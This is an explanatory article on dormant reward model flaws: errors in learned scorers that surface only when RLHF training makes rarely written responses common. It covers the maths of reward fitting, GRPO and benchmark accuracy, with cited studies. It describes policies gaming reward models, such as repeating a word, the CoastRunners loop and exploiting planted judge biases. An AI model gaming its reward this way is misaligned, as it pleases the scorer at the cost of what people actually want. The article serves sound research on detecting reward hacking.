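# Dormant reward model flaws: errors that stay hidden until training finds them

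## What is a dormant reward model flaw?

A reward model scores responses during the training of chatbots and other language models. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. A training run can go through thousands or even millions of batches of responses, so asking people to judge them all would cost too much. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent and lower-scoring behaviour less frequent.

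Every reward model gets some scores wrong. A dormant flaw is an error on responses that the language model almost never writes. It does no harm, and ordinary tests do not reveal it, until training makes those responses common. Errors on responses that are already common affect training immediately, and developers have a fair chance of noticing them.

### Fitting the scorer to comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on the method, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The annotator picks a response that names Rayleigh scattering, in which the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over a response that mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and attributes the color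 to physics.

The scorer itself is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a finished response into a single number. To fit that number to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the formula puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

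Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. Fitting means adjusting the scorer's parameters until the average loss over all pairs is small.

Suppose the scorer first gives the Rayleigh response 4.2 and the vague one 5.2. The difference is −1, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The adjustments raise the first score and lower the second. When the scores reach 7 and 4, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

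The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both would change nothing, so a score can be wrong only in relation to the scores of other responses. The loss also covers only the responses in the data set, so the score of a response unlike any of them depends on whatever general pattern the network learned from them. This pattern can vary between reward models. According to *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards to the output of the language model in training.

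### Training the policy on the scores

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, in which even a very strange response has a nonzero probability.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that accompanies the course, sets out the training loop. The policy generates responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Each sampled response is a rollout. In one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy produces a whole group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each rollout an advantage:

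advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The slightly changed policy then generates the next batch.

For example, a group of four responses to the sky question might include three vague ones that score 4 and one that names Rayleigh scattering and scores 7. The average is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 1.30. The good response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each vague one gets −0.58, so the policy shifts towards the good answer. A response that the policy did not sample has no advantage and no direct effect on the update, whatever score the reward model would have given it, which is why a flaw can stay dormant.

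Developers often add a brake, the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning and charges the current policy for moving away from it. For a single response the charge is

β × ln(probability now / probability under the frozen copy)

where β is a number that the developers choose. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has gone from 1% to 10% loses 0.23 points of reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, calls the penalty critical when the reward comes from a learned model, because the policy will otherwise exploit the model's imperfections. Developers often weaken or drop it when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, and the penalty has become less common overall as that kind of training has spread.

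### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward is the quality that this score should measure, and usually nobody can compute it. Proxies are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward.

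A related term, overoptimisation, describes a training run in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, but past some point the proxy keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. To observe this, experimenters use a second scorer, the gold reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. In the best-known experiment, summarised in Lambert's *Lecture 9*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small proxy reward models on the judgements of a larger gold model. They then trained policies on the proxies alone and saw the gold score peak and decline.

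An overoptimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy no longer tracks what people want. Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task.

Best-of-N sampling, like reinforcement learning, searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't change the language model. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the chance of finding a response that the reward model overrates.

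### The same reward model, two policies

A reward model has a dormant flaw, with respect to a given policy, when two conditions hold:

- The reward model scores some response wrongly, relative to other responses to the same prompt.
- The current policy almost never produces that response.

An invented example shows what the second condition adds. The prompt is again the question about the sky, and for simplicity there are only three possible responses.

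| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Probability, policy A | Probability, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: vague but roughly right | 4 | 4 | about 90% | 80% |
| Good: explains Rayleigh scattering | 7 | 7 | about 10% | 10% |
| Rare and bad: the word "Rayleigh" repeated for a page | 0 | 10 | one in a billion | 10% |

Under policy A, the average proxy reward and the average true reward are both 4.3. Even if a training run drew a million rollouts for this one prompt, the chance of getting a page of "Rayleigh" would be about one in a thousand. Nearly every group contains only ordinary and good responses. The reward model ranks these correctly, so training moves the policy towards the good ones, as it would with a perfect reward model.

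Policy B earns a higher average proxy reward, 4.9, and a lower average true reward, 3.9. A group with two ordinary responses, one good one and one page of "Rayleigh" has scores of 4, 4, 7 and 10. The good response now gets an advantage of only +0.30, while the page of "Rayleigh", the worst response, gets +1.51, so training reinforces the repetition most. Best-of-16 sampling also returns the page of "Rayleigh" about 81% of the time with policy B, compared with roughly once in 60 million tries with policy A.

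The reward model is the same in both cases. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, it is hackable in both, because moving probability from the ordinary response to the repetition raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The cases differ in whether the policy is close to producing the repetition.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a flaw like this can be harmless even when training takes every possible response into account, so the harmlessness is not just luck in sampling. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single prompt and a simple type of policy. In the plainest version of the model, the push on a response equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. For policy A, the push is +0.27 for the good response and about six billionths for the repetition. The paper also shows that if the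 proxy and the true reward differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either one yields nearly the same policy. That guarantee covers a training run of fixed length, so it does not rule out the flaw having an effect later.

Policy B could be another company's model, or it could be policy A after more training. A flaw surfaces when the policy produces the wrongly scored responses often enough for training to reinforce them. How fast they then spread depends on how frequent they are and how far their scores exceed the rest. This can still happen despite the KL penalty. If the repetition went from one in a billion responses to one in ten, the penalty at a β of 0.1 would be about 1.8 points, reducing its score to 8.2, which is still higher than the good response's score.

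"Almost never" has no sharp boundary, and its meaning depends on how many responses training or testing will draw. A probability of one in a million is negligible in a small experiment but not in a run with ten million rollouts. The direction of the error also matters. A flaw is dangerous when it scores a bad response above good ones. Scoring a rare bad response too low is harmless, because training would make that response less likely anyway, while scoring a rare excellent response too low is a missed opportunity.

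### Errors that look similar

A visible bias is an error that already affects common responses. Length is the standard example. Users tend to see longer answers as more thorough and trustworthy, and Lambert describes length as the surface feature that training rewards most and overoptimises most easily. Almost any group of rollouts contains both longer and shorter responses, so a reward model that overrates length distorts the advantages from the first batch onward. A developer can also find the bias by plotting scores against word counts. The bias may still lead to a dormant flaw if it pushes the policy to write responses longer than any that annotators compared.

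Label noise is error or inconsistency in the annotators' choices. People misread and misclick, and a single score doesn't fully capture their preferences. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex. Purely random mistakes mostly blur the differences between scores. If annotators tick the wrong box in one comparison out of ten, the Rayleigh response wins 86% of its comparisons with the vague one instead of 95%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 3 points to about 1.8. The order stays the same, and more labels would make the estimate more precise. More labels of the same kind do little to fix a dormant flaw, because annotators don't see the response it affects.

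Rewards that people write by hand can also have flaws that stay hidden until training finds them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and didn't finish the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. People can read a hand-written rule, and once they understand the loophole they can rewrite it. A reward model has no such line to correct because its error is spread over the parameters of a network, and the people who trained it may not know which responses the error affects.

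Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI warned that a learned reward could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal, because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that produce badly wrong outputs. AI safety researchers later discussed this informally as a problem in its own right, under the name "reward model hacking". They assumed, for the sake of argument, that the human judgements were perfect and merely expensive. Even then, a reward model fitted to a limited number of judgements can go wrong on inputs far from its training data. There are vastly more strange inputs than familiar ones, and a network that fits the familiar ones well may still score some strange input higher than any good response.

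Developers can keep collecting human judgements during training and refit the reward model as errors surface. This works when the policy drifts into bad responses by trial and error and the first few do little damage. It works less well for a system that can plan, which might go straight to a high-scoring action it has never tried and do harm before anyone could correct the score. That discussion left open whether more capable reward models will generalise well enough to avoid this problem.

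## Why do accuracy tests miss these flaws?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the highest score. They measure this on annotated pairs held out from training or on a public benchmark. Training a language model with the reward model would be a more direct test, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) prohibitively expensive.

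### What the tests contain

Each test item has a prompt, one preferred response and one or more rejected responses. Over N items,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[score of preferred response > highest score among rejected responses]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets 50% with one rejected response per item and 25% with three.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy, and about 70% of them come from real, previously unpublished chats. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of which is right. The best reward model tested in the paper scored 84.1 out of 100.

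The responses come from 20 language models or from people. Some of the bad ones are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a math problem. For others, the researchers told a model to insert subtle factual errors, or altered the question slightly so that the answer would miss the point of the original. These are all mistakes that chatbots already make or that somebody thought to ask for, so they are unlikely to include a page of the word "Rayleigh", the rare bad response in the earlier example.

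Some test builders pair an excellent response with deliberately damaged copies of it. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* argues that such pairs do not represent the responses a reward model scores during training. For the benchmark it describes, Frick and colleagues instead used large-scale human preferences and questions with checkable answers. That makes the comparisons more natural, but the responses still come from models that exist at the time of the test.

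### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a flaw affects a fraction p of the responses in some pool, and a tester draws n responses from that pool at random. The chance that at least one of them is affected is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.00001 and n = 2,000, the chance is about 2%. The table gives the chance for other values. Its middle column uses roughly the number of responses in RewardBench 2, at four per prompt, and its last column represents a training run with a million rollouts, assuming that p stays fixed.

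| Share of responses affected | 2,000 test responses | 7,460 test responses | 1,000,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 7% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 63% |

A tester would need to draw about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000. A training run can easily draw that many, so it is often a more thorough search for the flaw than the earlier test.

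Even if a test draws the flawed response, it exposes the error only when it pairs that response with a better one that has a lower score. Suppose the reward model gives the page of "Rayleigh" a 5, the vague answer a 4 and the good explanation a 7. A benchmark that compared the page with the good explanation would record a correct ranking, and only a comparison with the vague answer would expose the error. Training could still reinforce the page, because it would have the highest score in a group of vague answers. If half of the possible pairings expose an error, the 2% chance falls to about 1%.

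A single error is also easy to overlook, even when a test exposes it. It lowers accuracy on 1,000 pairs by 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error of an 80% score on that many pairs is about 1.3 points. Accuracy also ignores the size of an error. A bad response that barely outscores a good one counts the same as one that outscores it by ten points.

The p in the formula is the flaw's frequency in the test pool, which can differ greatly from its frequency in the policy's responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the pool in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained one reward model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public data set whose responses came from other models. This reward model ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs sampled from the policy they were about to train. Another, trained only on pairs from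 that policy, scored 63% on UltraFeedback and 66% on the policy's responses. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's responses gave poor results in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Sampling test responses from the policy gives a better picture of the errors that will come up first in training. It rarely reveals dormant flaws, because by definition they almost never appear in such samples. The responses that would reveal them come from a later policy, which doesn't exist before training.

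### Where the errors come from

Preference data are sparse compared with what training explores. The public Skywork data set has about 77,000 comparisons, so it contains at most 154,000 responses. A training run with a million rollouts samples more than six times as many, from a policy that keeps changing. The reward model can generalize incorrectly to unfamiliar responses in several ways.

A reward model may rank responses correctly by relying on a feature that merely accompanies quality. Training lowers the loss by using anything that separates preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not the annotators cared about it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Some answers should include an apology, and the error may do little harm while the policy apologises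 about as often as the responses in the data did. But the same pattern could give a very high score to a response that contains little except apologies, and annotators would probably never have compared such a response with another.

Held-out pairs often share the misleading feature, in which case the error can even raise accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. The correct solutions are human-written and tend to skip steps, while the incorrect ones come from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF and tend to be wordy. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 407 for machine-written solutions that spelled out each step. A reward model could do well on such pairs by scoring short solutions highly, without checking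 any mathematics.

A pattern can also come from the pretrained language model that a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. One developer had fitted a Llama version and a Gemma version to the same preference data, and the top answers were still variants of "Freedom" for the first and "Love" for the second.

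To check the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the pretrained model. With the Skywork data, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. With another data set, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after 100,000.

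Ranking "love" above "freedom" is hardly an error, and one-word answers are far from the long responses that policies usually write. But the experiment shows that two reward models can be trained on the same human judgements, do well on the same benchmark and still give systematically different scores to responses outside the benchmark. Training on human comparisons changes what a reward model inherits from its pretrained model, good or bad, only where the comparisons bear on it.

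### Do test scores predict the result of training?

Accuracy could still be useful if reward models that score higher on tests also tend to produce better policies. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this relationship as poorly understood, although most benchmarks use accuracy. The evidence is mixed, and in some cases where accuracy fails to predict policy quality, the reason has nothing to do with dormant flaws.

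Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each in turn served as the gold reward model, the stand-in for the true reward, while the others served as proxies. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's performance after optimisation. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The result was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently. The correlations may also overstate how well accuracy predicts performance, because these reward models differed mainly in how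 much label noise they had learned, a kind of error that accuracy measures well.

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the test responses. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-N, pairs from the middle and the bottom were more informative. They attribute this to PPO optimising harder and moving the policy towards high-scoring responses, which makes errors among those responses matter more.

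Malik and colleagues found a larger gap between best-of-n sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the score distinguished the poor ones from the rest, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. A reward model built on a different line of models from the policy often did badly despite a high score.

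The rarity of some errors may partly explain this gap. Best-of-16 chooses among 16 responses from an unchanged language model, so its results depend mostly on errors that are already common, which a benchmark of ordinary responses can measure. PPO changes the model, which can then produce responses that neither the benchmark nor a sample of 16 would contain. But the PPO runs didn't isolate this effect, and the mismatch between reward model and policy also had a strong effect.

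Better test design can help with the common errors. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a mathematics test, using 14 reward models. They measured each reward model's overoptimisation directly, as the gap between the proxy and true reward curves in best-of-N sampling up to N = 1,024. With one language model generating the answers, a test built like the original RewardBench explained about 3% of the variation in overoptimisation. A test that compared one correct solution with nine incorrect ones from various models explained 94%.

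Even that result provides little information about very rare responses. Drawing 1,024 samples for each of 500 problems produces 512,000 responses, so a flaw that affects one response in 100,000 would appear in about five problems and barely change the curves. A test can therefore predict this measure almost perfectly and still miss a dormant flaw. The researchers also caution against treating the measure as the goal, because the designs that tracked it most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results.

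Low correlations can also arise without any wrong rankings. Razin and colleagues compressed their gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The resulting model had perfect accuracy, but it gave nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy was likely to write, so training had only a weak signal. The true reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses, and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model's presence in a small group of reward models. It was also measured early in training. With longer training, the true reward under an inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and could fall.

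### Counting only the harmful errors

If some wrong rankings do no damage, a metric that leaves them out might predict training better. Shang and colleagues tested this idea with harm-aware accuracy. For each prompt they estimate V, the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses, and count an item as correct when

highest score among rejected responses < the larger of (score of preferred response, V)

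V is included because training generally doesn't make a response more likely if its score is below the policy's average. In the sky example, policy A's average is 4.3. If a rejected response scores 4 and the preferred one 3.5, plain accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy does not. If the rejected response is the page of "Rayleigh", which scores 10, both measures count an error, but only if the test includes that page.

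The experiment used 13 reward models, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The researchers trained each language model on UltraFeedback prompts three times with each reward model, and averaged the gain in true reward as measured by a separate gold reward model. They then checked how well each metric, computed before training, predicted the reward models' ranking by that gain.

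Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did, and picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to a better choice than picking by plain accuracy. But none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. The researchers found similar trends with other prompts, with another gold reward model and with a GPT model judging the final responses. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set, which fits their suggestion that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses. They add that rankings carry only coarse information about the true reward, which may limit how well any metric based on rankings alone can predict the gains.

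Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to test examples that the policy was unlikely to write. If errors on improbable responses were distorting the accuracy figures, this should have improved the predictions, but it did not help consistently. They conclude that, for these data and models, improbable responses in the test set are not a main cause of the weak correlations.

This finding applies only to responses that were already in the test set, since weighting cannot add a missing response. The weights also came from the language model before training, so they would shrink the contribution of a response that training later made common. Detecting dormant flaws requires giving such responses more weight.

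The weights also understate how much probabilities differ. To avoid penalising long responses, the researchers used the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. If two 200-token responses average 0.6 and 0.5 per token, their weights differ by a factor of 1.2, but the policy is about seven quadrillion times as likely to write the first as the second. So the experiment gives little reason to think rare responses are unimportant during training. It mainly suggests that they are not what makes existing accuracy scores misleading.

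### More accurate judges, worse policies

Some recent reward models are judges that write a verdict instead of returning a number from an extra layer. Their accuracy also does not consistently predict how good the trained policy will be, though it did in one comparison. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions using judges that check a response against a list of criteria. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge, read through a small classifier on its internal state, scored 0.835 on a fixed set of responses, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.609. The smaller judge also produced the better policy, with a final score of 0.643 against 0.594.

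*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a larger study of creative writing, found the opposite. It compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge about pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answer at once wrote stories that the gold judge rated higher.

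Training raised one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83% of the test pairs. The policy trained with the improved judge first rose to a gold rating of 803, on a scale computed from head-to-head comparisons. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for just as long with the original judge.

The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the test pairs contained only stories written by people, while the policy wrote its own and changed as it learned. One would expect a rise followed by a fall if training had reached stories that the improved judge overrated, though the study does not identify those stories.

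## When does training reach a flaw, and how fast does it then spread?

Chance largely determines when the policy first writes a response that a dormant flaw affects. How fast that response then spreads depends on the scores of the other responses in its group, how similar it is to what the policy already writes, and what else the policy can learn.

### The first meeting

The detection formula for tests, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to training. A run of 200 steps with 512 rollouts per step draws 102,400 rollouts. If a flaw affects one response in 100,000, there is about a 64% chance that at least one rollout triggers it. The chance is 40% for a run half as long and 99.4% for a run of 1,000 steps.

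Training first reaches the flaw after 195 steps on average, but the timing varies widely. Out of 100 identical 200-step runs, about ten would reach it within 20 steps, and 36 would finish without reaching it.

Each time training samples the response, the wait for the next time gets shorter, even while the response is still rare. For example, if each sampling made the response ten times as likely, the expected wait would be 195 steps for the first, about 20 more for the second and about 2 more for the third. On a graph of the whole run, the flaw would seem to appear suddenly.

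The choice of prompts also affects whether training reaches a flaw. A flaw that appears in one in 100,000 responses could be equally likely on every prompt, or it could appear in one response in 100 on one prompt in 1,000. In the second case, a run without those prompts is unlikely to reach the flaw. A more varied set of prompts exposes training to more kinds of flaw but leaves fewer rollouts for each.

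### One high score in an ordinary group

Because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides by the group's standard deviation, one high score in an ordinary group earns a large advantage. For rewards of 0 and 1, *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives the advantage of a successful rollout as

√((1 − r) / r)

where r is the share of successful rollouts in the group. The same formula holds for any two scores. If one rollout in 16 scores higher than the rest and the others tie, r is 1/16 and its advantage is √15, or 3.87. Each of the others gets −0.26. The size of the lead cancels out, so a response that leads by a tenth of a point gets the same advantage as one that leads by ten points.

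Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a rare high score still stands out. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers to the question about the sky, 14 vague ones score 4 and two good ones score 7. Each good answer then gets an advantage of +2.65. If a page of "Rayleigh" replaces one vague answer and the flaw gives it a score of 10, the page gets the largest advantage, +3.13, and each good answer's advantage falls by about half, to +1.34.

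*TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, treats these large advantages as a source of unstable training and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. With a batch standard deviation of 1.5, a response that scores half a point above 15 tied ones would get an advantage of only 0.31. A six-point lead would still give 3.75, so the change reduces the effect of small reward errors much more than that of large ones.

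### Which errors attract probability?

A large advantage matters little if the response almost never appears. Shang and colleagues worked out how the two combine in a simplified policy, a linear softmax. Each response y has a feature vector φ(y), a list of numbers describing it. The policy multiplies these by its parameters and adds them up to get a logit, and the probability of the response is proportional to e raised to its logit. Their Proposition 1 gives the speed at which training changes the logit:

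rate of change = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here π is the probability of a response y, and A is its score minus the policy's average score. The sum runs over all other responses z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is large when z and y have similar features. The term before the sum is y's own contribution, and the sum is the contribution from the other responses.

Shang and colleagues used this equation to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward.

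| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end in reward hacking |
| A bad response, commoner than the best one, gets a middling score above the policy's average | Harmful: the policy can stall around it |
| A wrong score lies below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless the response is actually the best one |
| A response that is improbable at the start gets a wrong score | Benign in a run of limited length |
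| A middling response, commoner than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy no longer stalls around it |

A dormant flaw is a benign error at the start of training and can become a harmful one later.

The beneficial errors help by avoiding a slowdown in learning that occurs even when the rewards are perfect. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a more common response had 0.8 and all others had −1. Training on these true rewards drew the policy to the 0.8 response, where it stagnated. When the proxy gave that response −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The rarer the best response was at the start, the more time this error saved.

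The same mathematics applies when the response with the highest proxy reward is a flaw. A common good response then takes the place of the middling one, gaining probability and delaying the flaw. Policy A from the sky example starts with 10% good answers and one page of "Rayleigh" in a billion responses. If the three kinds of response share no features, then by the time good answers reach 99%, the page is about a third as likely as it was at the start. An error that underrates common good answers would remove this delay, so training could reach a flaw sooner, just as such an error can speed up the discovery of an excellent response.

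### How long can a rare error stay harmless?

Proposition 2 puts a number on the benign period. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on some set of responses, the policies trained on them stay within a distance ε of each other for a training time T, provided that the starting probability p of that set satisfies

p ≤ 2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

Δ is the largest reward error, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Training time here is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so its units do not translate directly into steps. Solving for T gives the guaranteed quiet period:

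T = ln(2ε / (Δp)) / (10B²)

With feature length 1, reward error 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the guaranteed quiet period is ln(0.02/p)/10, where p is the flaw's starting probability. The period is 0.99 for a flaw that starts at one in a million. For a flaw a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, it is 2.37, only about 2.4 times as long.

The guarantee is so short because it has to cover the worst case, in which other responses help the flaw along. If responses have nothing in common, the sum in Proposition 1 disappears and a rare response has only its own push. With just two unrelated responses of feature length 1, the equation for the rarer, higher-scoring one works out as

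dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

where Δ is now its lead in score. The probability p appears squared because rarity slows the response twice. It makes the push on the logit small, and a given rise in the logit then adds little to an already small probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation of the same form for GRPO, with normalised advantages in place of the raw lead.

Under this equation, the flaw takes over in a time of about 1/(2Δp), so a flaw a million times rarer takes a million times as long. Shang and colleagues prove a related result for more than two unrelated responses. A rare response with the top score can take over within a time of order 1/p if no other response gains probability, but it takes longer if a common response with a middling score does.

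If similar, more common responses instead push the flaw's logit up at a steady rate, its odds grow exponentially, and the time it needs to take over depends on ln(1/p). The table compares the three calculations for a reward error or lead of 1, assuming a push of 0.1 from similar responses.

| Calculation | p = one in a million | p = one in a trillion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quiet period | 0.99 | 2.37 | 2.4 |
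| Takeover with help from similar responses | 138 | 276 | 2 |
| Takeover with no help | 500,000 | 500 billion | 1,000,000 |

Rarity alone is therefore not enough to predict how long a flaw will stay dormant. If the page of "Rayleigh" is unlike anything else the policy writes, the flaw may stay dormant for longer than any training run could last. But if the reward model slightly overrates every extra mention of "Rayleigh", answers with three mentions get positive advantages, which makes answers with four more likely, and so on up to a full page. If this raised the page's logit by 0.1 per step relative to other answers, its share of answers would rise from one in a billion to one in ten in about 185 steps.

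The theory simplifies real training in three ways. It covers a single prompt, so nothing can spread from one prompt to another. It assumes exact gradients, so every response contributes a little to the update at every moment. In a real run, a rare response has no effect for perhaps hundreds of steps, then causes one large update when it is sampled. The theory also uses a linear softmax policy, whose features stay fixed, while a neural network's features change as it learns.

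Shang and colleagues tested the stalling effect on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model was initially much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could then work better. This did not happen with every such pair, so factors other than the starting probabilities also matter.

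### Spread from similar responses

Training starts to favor a feature that the reward model overrates sooner if that feature tends to occur in responses that deserve a high score anyway. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by planting biases in a language model judge. The judge's score rose by half a point whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

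The researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before the policy had exploited any of the biases. They calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. They then recorded when exploitation began, using the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
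|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the features that correlated with success surfaced first. Proposition 1 predicts this pattern, since training on good answers also reinforces whatever those answers have in common, but three runs per task are weak evidence. Two other biases, blessings in the instruction task and layout in the health task, never surfaced. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely and would have needed many more training steps.

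In five of the six runs, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was layout, which this policy produced in only 66% of trials when asked for it directly, against at least 95% for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point, although the rise began earlier with a larger bonus. The researchers attribute the consistent pace to the difficulty of producing the layout. Normalisation may also contribute, because the size of a bonus largely cancels out once the bonus determines which rollouts score highest.

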